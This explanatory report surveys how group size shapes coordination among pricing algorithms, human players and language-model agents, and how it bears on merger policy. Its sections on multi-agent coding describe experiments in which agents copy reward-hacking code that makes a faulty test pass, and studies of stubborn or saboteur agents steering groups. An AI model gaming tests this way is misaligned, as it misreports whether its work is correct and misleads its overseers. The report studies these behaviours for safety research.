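German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. They have had to report price changes in real time since 2013, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that in places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

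The researchers could not observe which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the study with the same title, they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. The measures include how often the station changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

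Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, whatever the conditions at any one of them. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and by much more for stations with local competitors than for those without. In local markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had.

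An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), made this comparison only for places with two stations. Margins did not change when only one station adopted pricing software, but rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre, when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which is consistent with programs that need time to learn. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

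These results concern the number of sellers that use software rather than the total number of sellers. Replacing a second human price-setter with a program made the market less competitive even though the number of stations stayed the same.

The researchers do not know which software each station used, so they cannot tell whether two adopters amount to two decision-makers or one. Two separate programs could have learned to match each other's price cuts, or both stations could have used the same vendor. Clark and Ershov explain that shared software can act as a hub that collects data from all its users and helps them coordinate. They cite research on how third parties help cartels share information and coordinate, including a book by Garrod, Harrington and Olczak (2021). The year's delay fits gradual learning better than a vendor that maximised its clients' joint profit from the start, but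 a vendor's program might also have needed time to learn.

The evidence on shared intermediaries is more direct in online advertising. The 2021 version of the petrol study cites Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019), who found that advertisers paid less when they bid through the same intermediaries, at the expense of the platform selling the ads.

### Rental software in the United States

The best-known dispute over shared pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022, renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software helped landlords collude. In 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million to renters, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

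If 50 landlords offered identical apartments in one city and set their rents separately, they would need a discount factor of at least 0.98 to sustain collusion. Shared software could lower that threshold if it set their rents jointly and kept them from undercutting those rents.

The federal government also sued RealPage in 2024, and later added several large landlords to the case. One of them, Greystar, agreed to restrictions that bear directly on whether landlords using the same software act as separate sellers. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) bars Greystar from using:

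- software that draws on other companies' nonpublic data, either when it recommends rents or in its training
- commercial software that sets its own minimum rents or limits how far a recommended rent can fall
- commercial software that requires Greystar to accept its recommendations or rewards it for doing so.

Greystar is also prohibited from agreeing with competing landlords to use a particular product. The restrictions on minimum rents and on accepting recommendations protect its ability to undercut its rivals. It can still use software that reads advertised rents, so rival landlords could receive similar recommendations from the same program.

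Keppo and colleagues say their experiment on unequal information supports restricting data in this way. But the seller in that experiment could not see its rival's past prices, whereas the judgment restricts only nonpublic data.

RealPage reached its own proposed settlement with the federal government in November 2025. ProPublica reports that the company would have to remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align competitors' prices, and stop surveying the market for nonpublic information. The government was still defending the agreement in court in May 2026 (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

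According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, a federal judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia can still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for residents. A judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District's case, as Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports.

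The settlements do not establish how much the software raised rents or how often landlords rejected its recommendations, so it is unclear whether the landlords acted as about 50 separate sellers or as far fewer.

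## How conventions form in populations of hundreds of agents

Larger groups can fail to coordinate even when their members, unlike colluding sellers, gain nothing by breaking the pattern, because each member must still guess what the others will do. Larger size hurts coordination most when a single unusual choice spoils the result for everyone.

### The weakest-link game

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil asked students to choose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each student's pay for a round, in dollars, was

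0.60 + 0.20 × lowest effort in the group − 0.10 × own effort

If everyone chooses effort level 7, each student earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Any effort level is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, because a student who goes one level higher pays 10 cents and gains nothing, while one who goes one level lower saves 10 cents but loses 20. Every student earns the most when everyone chooses 7, so nobody is tempted to defect. But choosing 7 is risky, because it pays only $0.10 if anyone else chooses 1.

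*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that first choices varied widely in groups of 14 to 16, but 72% of the students had reached effort 1 within ten rounds. In pairs that stayed together, 90% had reached effort 7 within seven rounds. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combines these results with those of later experiments. The table shows the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round.

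| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Doubt about the others can explain this pattern, as it could in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's dilemma games. If every other member chooses either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only when there is at least a 50% chance that all of them choose 7. A student in a pair must therefore be 50% confident in the other person, while a student in a group of 15 must be 95% confident in each of the other 14.

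Changing the rules supported this explanation. When effort cost nothing, 96% of the students in large groups chose effort 7 by the fifth round, so they understood the game. When the cost returned, 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds. In another version, with groups of nine, pay depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Because one cautious person can lower a group's minimum but hardly moves its median, these groups settled at their first-round median instead of falling to the lowest effort.

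Large groups can also sustain high effort if they start small. In Weber's experiment, groups that began with 12 people all ended with a lowest effort of 1. He then started with pairs and gradually grew them to 12. Several of these groups kept their lowest effort above 1, some at 7, but only when newcomers had seen the group's earlier results. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let people leave groups or merge them, and large groups with efficient outcomes prevailed in most communities.

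### Majority-following among language models

If agents follow the majority, as in the median game, one unusual choice does little damage. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026), in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, tested whether language models follow the majority in groups of up to 1,000. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the method in detail.

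Half the agents started with one meaningless option, such as the letter k, and half with another, such as z. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' current choices and asked which option it would support. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing, and nothing in the prompt told them to follow the majority. The researchers randomly swapped the two options to cancel any preference for one of them. This did not work for "yes" and "no" because the models' preference for "yes" was too strong.

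The size of the majority is

m = (agents choosing the first option − agents choosing the second) / all agents

It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone has chosen the first option. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option approximately followed

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If 60% of the group supports the first option, *m* is 0.2. An agent then chooses that option 50% of the time when β is 0, 60% when β is 1, 69% when β is 2 and 77% when β is 3.

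A majority can therefore grow only if β is greater than 1. When β is 1, a 60% majority attracts about 60% of new choices, so it does not grow. When β is 2, it attracts 69%, and the larger majority then attracts an even larger share, until about 98% of the group agrees.

The same formula describes a simple model of a magnet. Each atom acts like a small compass needle and tends to line up with the others, while heat turns the needles at random. When the magnet is cool enough, most of the needles point the same way. The majority force corresponds to the inverse of temperature, so a model with a weak majority force behaves like a hot magnet.

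### The critical group size

De Marzo and colleagues count a group as coordinated only when every agent agrees, which requires a majority force of about half the natural logarithm of the group size:

β > ½ × ln N

They derive this from the size of random fluctuations, but a simpler argument gives the same answer. When everyone agrees, the next agent to choose picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). With *N* agents, about N × e^(−2β) will disagree with the rest at any time, and this number falls below one when β exceeds ½ × ln N.

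With a majority force of 2, for example, the critical size is e⁴, or about 55 agents. The formula for P(m) implies that once a majority has formed, a group of 20 is unanimous about two-thirds of the time. In a group of 500, about ten agents dissent at any time, and the whole group agrees about 1/19,000 of the time. The time needed to reach agreement grows with the logarithm of the group size below the critical size and exponentially above it.

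For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew, while the force needed for unanimity rose. The critical group size is the size at which the two forces are equal.

| Model | Critical group size | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 | – |

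The figures for the largest groups are based on little data. De Marzo and colleagues timed GPT-4 Turbo in only three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000. With 50 agents, they ran each model 20 times, and each agent chose about ten times per run. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in every run, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it before the runs ended.

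The critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and on five other benchmarks. Better counting does not explain this growth, because GPT-4 Turbo followed majorities well and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo was more accurate at identifying the more common letter in a nearly balanced list of 501 (80% correct, compared with 75%). All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so the study does not show how much larger the critical size is for the far more capable models of 2026.

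De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships. Öz (2026) cautions in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only saw a list of choices. Dunbar's number also does not measure how many people could agree on one of two letters if they could see everyone's current choice.

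### Conventions learned in pairs

People usually learn a convention from the few others they meet, without seeing what everyone does. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studies this in LLM agents with a naming game. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings, and the prompt does not mention that it belongs to a larger population.

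Populations of 24 agents running the same model settled on one name, although no agent had an incentive to make the whole population agree. Three of the four models agreed within 15 rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 also agreed in about as many rounds, with the number of meetings per round scaled to population size. Populations could also agree when choosing from 26 letters.

Some names won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start. With a choice of Q or M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to show a bias. An imbalance appeared after two meetings. An agent that first played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, returned to M 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite experience returned to Q only 45% of the time. Agents therefore used M more, others met it more often, and M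 became the more likely convention.

### What a larger population changes

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the naming game to populations of more than 10,000 agents. Calling a language model for every choice would have been too expensive, but an agent that chooses between two words and remembers five meetings can have only 1,365 different memories. They measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate the agents.

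Nearly all populations reached agreement at every size. Increasing the population mainly made the winning word easier to predict. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "African" and "White" as a name, "African" won 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and essentially always with 1,000. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small population, but they average out in a large one, where even a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories determines the result.

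The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Size could also reverse a preference, as with Llama 3.1, where a single agent preferred "straight" to "gay" but populations of six or more favoured "gay". A test with a few agents might therefore predict the wrong convention for a larger population.

However, large Llama populations often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". For the second pair, the mathematical analysis showed that agreement on either word was unstable, so the population kept using both.

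Agents who remember five meetings can agree in larger populations than agents who see everyone's choice. Flint and colleagues point to this difference in information, and a memory of five meetings does stay the same length as the population grows. But the two studies also define agreement differently. Flint and colleagues require at least 98% of recent meetings to produce a match, while the other study requires unanimity. A group in the other study with a constant majority force of 2.4 would meet the 98% threshold at any size, because about 99% of its agents would support the same option, but it would not reach unanimity above about 120 agents.

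Some of the failures in De Marzo and colleagues' study therefore reflect a few dissenters in a group that mostly agrees. For some models, though, the majority force fell below 1 in large groups, so no lasting majority could form and those groups failed by either standard.

### How many agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly populations held to a convention. They started with 24 or 48 agents that all remembered using the same name, then introduced committed agents that always used a different one. With enough committed agents, the whole population switched. Otherwise, most of the other agents kept using the old name.

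The share of committed agents needed to displace an established name ranged from 2% with Llama 3, about one agent in 48, to 67% with Llama 2. A name that populations already tended to choose was harder to displace. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the name they were less likely to choose without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, which Ashery and colleagues cite, the threshold was about 25%.

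The study did not test whether the required share changes with population size. De Marzo and colleagues' formula gives a rough prediction for large groups whose members see everyone's choice. It predicts that agents who never change their minds can overturn a unanimous majority once they make up about 24% of the group if the majority force is 3, or 16% if it is 2. This share doesn't depend on group size when the majority force is fixed, but the force usually weakens in larger groups, so a smaller share might be enough.

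Once a group has switched, it may not switch back. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a follow-up by De Marzo and others, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, including views on the environment and social justice. According to Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, a few stubborn agents could flip a population to an opinion its members would not have chosen individually, and the others kept that opinion even after the stubborn agents had left. Groups of 50 sometimes became stuck on such an opinion without any stubborn agents, because an early majority happened to favour it.

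### Groups told to agree that still fail

Agents told to agree have failed to do so in much smaller groups, although De Marzo told Dolan that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents. They gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and told the group to converge on one of these starting numbers. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short explanation, saw all the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

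When no agent was trying to cause trouble, groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of games and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most failures occurred because the agents ran out of time rather than stopping with the wrong answer. The model mattered more than group size, with agents running the larger of two Qwen3 models succeeding 67.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the smaller one. Just telling the larger model's agents that saboteurs might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

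These groups had a harder task than choosing between two letters. They had to agree on a number, recognise that they had agreed, and vote to stop. Four agents started with about four different numbers and 16 started with about 14, so adding agents also added options. The decline therefore reflects more options as well as more agents. Both models were also small by 2026 standards.

When Berdoz and colleagues added one actual saboteur to a group of eight honest agents running the larger model, the success rate collapsed. Classical computer science shows that agents following a suitable fixed procedure can reach agreement if fewer than a third of them misbehave, so ten agents can tolerate three saboteurs. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that language-model agents could fail to agree even when the share of saboteurs was well below this limit. Agreement was possible in these groups,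 but the agents did not find a reliable way to reach it by themselves.

### Networks, preferences and mixed models

In all these experiments, any agent could interact with or observe any other. Real agents may deal with only a few partners, and the pattern of connections can affect whether a group agrees. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) describes a game in which players see only their neighbours and may prefer different outcomes. In an experiment by Suri, people reached consensus in 20 of 27 games when a few players had many connections, but in 11 of 27 when the connections were random. These results may not carry over to language models. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the network did not affect cooperation among language-model agents the way it typically does among people.

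In both the majority-following and naming-game experiments, all agents in a population also ran the same model. When Flint and colleagues gave agents a choice between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations tended to settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations tended to settle on "his". Agents in a mixed population could therefore favor different conventions, and the population might take longer to agree or might split into groups, but Flint and colleagues did not test one.

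## How imitation and joint work change as agent groups grow

Unlike a convention, which is useful to an agent only if others follow it too, a trick for passing a test works whatever the other agents do. An agent can therefore pick it up from a single colleague, and the size of the group matters less than how many colleagues' work the agent can see. When agents build one program together, the task gets harder as their number grows, because each agent's part has to fit the parts the others are writing.

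### Copying a cheat that passed

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it. One test's expected result was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular test inputs and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

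Only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6-luna cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each with a label, accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6-terra |
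|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect. But in all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying.

A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions rather than to working in a group. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it. Team size made almost no difference when the record was empty. None of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

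### What rejecting the cheat changed

An accepted cheat suggests to an agent that the group tolerates cheating, and it also provides working code. Rejecting the cheat removes the sign of tolerance but leaves the code available. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

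Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came early. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced that number to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the difference disappeared without the earlier conversation.

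### Spread through networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over several rounds and saw only the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, which left 191 free to choose. In the clustered networks, an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, which was rare in the random networks.

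Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it was 12% in that later round.

Copying the planted cheater cannot explain the initial 11%, because its six neighbours made up only 3% of the 191 agents. At least 8% of the agents without a cheating neighbour must therefore have cheated in that first round. Seeing honest teammates fail may be a second cause. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, but none did when the record was empty. The overall figure of 2% is probably lower than 8% because it includes the second problem, on which all 3,055 submissions, a third of the networks' total,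 followed the rule. A planted cheat can therefore also fail to spread at all.

The total number of agents affects how long a behaviour takes to reach everyone. In a clustered network, cheating that spreads one step per round can reach at most 60 agents in four rounds, whether the network has 256 members or a million. In a random network of 256, it can reach nearly everyone in that time. Cheating spread somewhat further in Vaid's random networks (34%) than in the clustered ones (26%), but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

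Imitation does not always weaken in larger groups, even when agents see everyone's choice. For most of the older models in the majority-following experiments, the majority's influence weakened as the group grew. In tests of three newer models, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* finds that this influence stayed about the same or grew slightly between 20 and 500 agents.

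### Whether copying grows or dies out

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derived a condition for copied cheating to grow. In their model, each agent looks at *k* programs drawn at random from those that passed in the previous round. Suppose a small fraction *x* of these are cheats. An agent then sees one with a probability of about *kx*, and having seen it, produces a working cheat of its own with probability θ. Agents that see no cheats write honest programs, which pass with probability *u*. Cheats therefore make up about *kx*θ/*u* of the next round's passing programs, which is *x* multiplied by

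R = kθ/u

A small amount of cheating grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. Suppose an agent sees five programs and, if one of them is a cheat, has a 10% chance of copying it. If honest attempts pass 80% of the time, R is 0.63 and cheating fades because honest programs crowd out the cheats. If a harder task lowers that pass rate to 30%, R is 1.67 and cheating grows.

The number of agents sets the starting share of cheating, though it does not appear in the formula. With R at 1.67, cheating takes about nine rounds to reach 10% of passing programs if it starts at one in 1,000, and between four and five rounds if it starts at one in 100.

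Models vary widely in how likely they are to copy other agents. Hu and colleagues trained an agent to cheat and showed its passing programs to other models. After seeing three of these programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 69% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Showing ten programs instead of three raised the rate from 52% to 85% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 9% to 41% for Qwen3-235B, but GPT-5.5 still hardly ever cheated. Agents have also picked up unwanted behaviour from one another outside such experiments, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the strength of that spread as unclear.

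### Fitting work together

Adding agents to a joint project creates more chances for their contributions to conflict. If any two contributions have a 1% chance of conflicting, a new one fits with all the others 91% of the time when there are nine others, but only 45% of the time when there are 79.

Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers in 12 hours. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and they submitted each change as a request to merge it into the main version. The share of requests they merged fell as groups grew, most steeply for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they completed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and they abandoned the ones that did.

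Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by working in separate files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, which is based on the share of each file that other agents wrote and gives more weight to files the agent mostly wrote itself. Small repairs to another agent's file therefore hardly affect the score, so these agents may have helped one another slightly more than the score reflects. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both merged a high share of their changes and did substantial work on common files.

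The changes the agents merged were not necessarily good, and every group produced a bad game. Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference.

Groups did better when their members' work was independent. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, a task in which one agent missing a flaw does not damage another's work. The group running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while separate agents with assigned search areas found 21 using about a quarter as much text. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those areas. Within them, the two methods used about the same amount of text per flaw.

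Experiments with small teams show in more detail why dependence matters. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of one to five agents 20 programming subtasks, some of which had to wait for others. They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science. If a fraction *p* of the work can proceed in parallel, *n* workers can finish it at most

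1 / [(1 − p) + p/n]

times as fast as one. With five agents, the limit is 3.6 when 90% of the work is parallel and only 1.2 when 20% is.

Most teams fell short of even these limits. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When agents divided the work themselves, the median team was slower than a single agent, working 0.88 times as fast. Agents in these teams overwrote one another's files and started subtasks before the prerequisites were ready. These teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned work, and sent more messages as they grew.

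As teams grow, the number of messages may not keep rising at the same rate. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) recorded every message and file exchange in 1,902 runs with teams of up to 16 coding agents. In smaller teams, the number of messages grew almost with the square of team size, but much of that growth came from agents introducing themselves at the start. Growth levelled off in the largest teams as agents turned to messages addressed to everyone.

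More communication did not guarantee that the agents' work fit together. In one task, each agent in a team of eight wrote one step of a calculation. All ten teams failed because they never settled whether to round the result at every step or only at the end. They discussed rounding in every run, but the decision concerned the boundary between two agents' steps, and neither agent was responsible for it.

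With better tools, adding agents can improve results instead of worsening them. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that catches conflicting changes as agents write them, instead of when they merge finished work. Using this system, teams essentially completed 7 of 16 projects when limited to two agents, 8 when limited to four, and 10 when limited to eight. Simple projects received only two agents, however high the limit.

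*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a much larger team of 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In an earlier project on the same theorem, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of what the others had done. In the new project, one agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and record finished work. They also started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results that the earlier project had proved.

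Mathematical proof suits this kind of division. Once the computer has accepted a statement, any agent can build on it without knowing how a colleague proved it. A team making a game has no automatic check on whether the game's parts belong together. Zhang and colleagues give no times for smaller teams on the same task, so the result shows that 1,000 agents can complete a joint project, but not how much the last few hundred contributed.

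### A town of 100 agents

In an economy, agents' decisions depend on one another even when they have no common project. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a simulation of a lakeside tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents worked, shopped and ran businesses, and owners could change prices and wages. Most runs covered two simulated weeks.

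When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each of those took in about three times as much. Total wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices whether tourists were few or many.

Agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions, even though an owner facing a crowd of customers could have raised a price alone. The steady prices are therefore not evidence of collusion or of a failure to coordinate. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation's design partly caused prices to stay steady, and they did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise prices would change this. Replacing the language model changed every outcome they compared. They never varied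 the number of agents, so the results don't show whether 10 owners would have responded to the tourists any better than 100.

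## What the evidence means for markets and large agent deployments

Competition authorities block some mergers partly because they expect sellers to coordinate more easily when there are fewer of them. Some AI-safety researchers likewise assume that coordination is harder in larger groups when they propose having many AI systems check one another. Others expect large populations of agents to create dangers that small groups do not.

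### Counting firms in merger review

US authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. Ten equal firms give an HHI of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100, to above 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The earlier thresholds were 200 and 2,500. If all firms are the same size before the merger, the presumption now covers a merger that reduces seven firms to six, whereas previously it applied only once a merger reduced five to four.

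For sellers that set their own prices, the newer threshold leaves a safety margin. In most experiments with people and learning programs, collusion fades somewhere between two and five sellers.

The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 3*, which covers the risk of coordination, treats pricing algorithms as tools that can make a market easier to observe. But simulated sellers can usually see every price whatever the size of the market, and adding a third seller still tends to lower prices, so knowing how observable a market is cannot replace counting its sellers.

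The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines in December 2026. They replace the 2004 and 2008 versions and apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats*, 2026). Under the 2004 version, the Commission considered whether firms could reach a common understanding, notice when one of them departed from it and punish that firm, and whether outsiders could upset the arrangement. The draft of the new version set market-share and HHI levels below which a merger of any type would be unlikely to raise concerns (Reed Smith, *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines*). The Commission says it will still block deals that give a few companies too much power at consumers' expense (The Brussels Times, *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability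 to compete*, 2026).

Merger rules do not apply when ten firms subscribe to the same pricing software, because no merger takes place. Authorities could count price-setters instead of firms, but the HHI would then be a misleading guide to collusion. The table assumes ten equal sellers of identical goods, with each vendor maximising its clients' joint profit.

| Who sets the ten prices | HHI by firm | HHI by price-setter | Discount factor needed to collude |
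|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate sellers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Two vendors with five clients each | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Two vendors, with seven clients and three | 1,000 | 5,800 | 0.70 |
| One vendor with nine clients, one independent seller | 1,000 | 8,200 | 0.90 |
| One vendor with ten clients | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The market with one independent seller is far more concentrated by the HHI than the market with two equal vendors, yet collusion is much harder to sustain there because the independent seller could gain so much by undercutting. The HHI does reflect a different risk, which is that a vendor with nine clients can raise prices without colluding if the goods differ. An authority would therefore need to know who sets each price, whether clients can depart from it, and how much the smallest independent seller could gain by undercutting.

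### Looking at incentives instead

Hanaki and Masiliūnas found no effect of the number of firms on average output when they held incentives fixed, and they want authorities to look at incentives directly. They point to a debate among economists about replacing concentration measures with an index of upward pricing pressure. When a merged firm raises the price of one product, some of the customers it loses switch to its other product. The pressure to raise the price is the share of lost customers who switch to the other product, multiplied by the profit on each of them.

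In the standard simulated market at competitive prices, the index is 0.108 for a merger between two of four sellers (33% of lost customers recaptured × a margin of 0.331) and 0.031 for a merger between two of ten. If a vendor sets five of the ten prices, its other four clients recapture 44% of the customers that one client loses, which gives an index of 0.123. By this measure, the vendor's contracts are slightly worse for buyers than a merger that turns four firms into three, although a count of firms would still show ten. This is a strong argument for an incentive test, provided the clients follow the vendor's prices.

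The index measures only what one price-setter gains by acting alone. An authority would need the Friedman index to judge the temptation to break tacit collusion, which requires estimates of sellers' profits from colluding, undercutting and competing. At most one of those profits appears in the firms' accounts, so the others have to be estimated from a model of demand.

Even perfect estimates of incentives would leave out expectations and learning. Group size mattered in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's dilemma games even though the critical discount factor stayed the same. In Lee's markets, outcomes varied widely between language models that faced identical payoffs. An authority that monitored only incentives would have missed both differences.

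### Entry, data limits and varied algorithms

Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage entry, especially in concentrated industries. Entry acts on several channels at once, since a new seller raises the temptation to undercut, adds doubt about what the others will do and complicates learning. But their own results suggest that one entrant may not be enough. Under logit demand, the average buyer's gain from the market is

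0.25 × ln[1 + sum over all sellers of exp((2 − price)/0.25)]

At the average prices sellers charged, this comes to 0.42 with two sellers, 0.35 with three, 0.73 with four and at most 0.90 with five. The third seller left buyers worse off even though it gave them another product. An industry with high fixed costs may not be able to support a fourth. Entry also doesn't make sellers less similar, so a newcomer that hires the same vendor as its rivals may not add a separate decision-maker.

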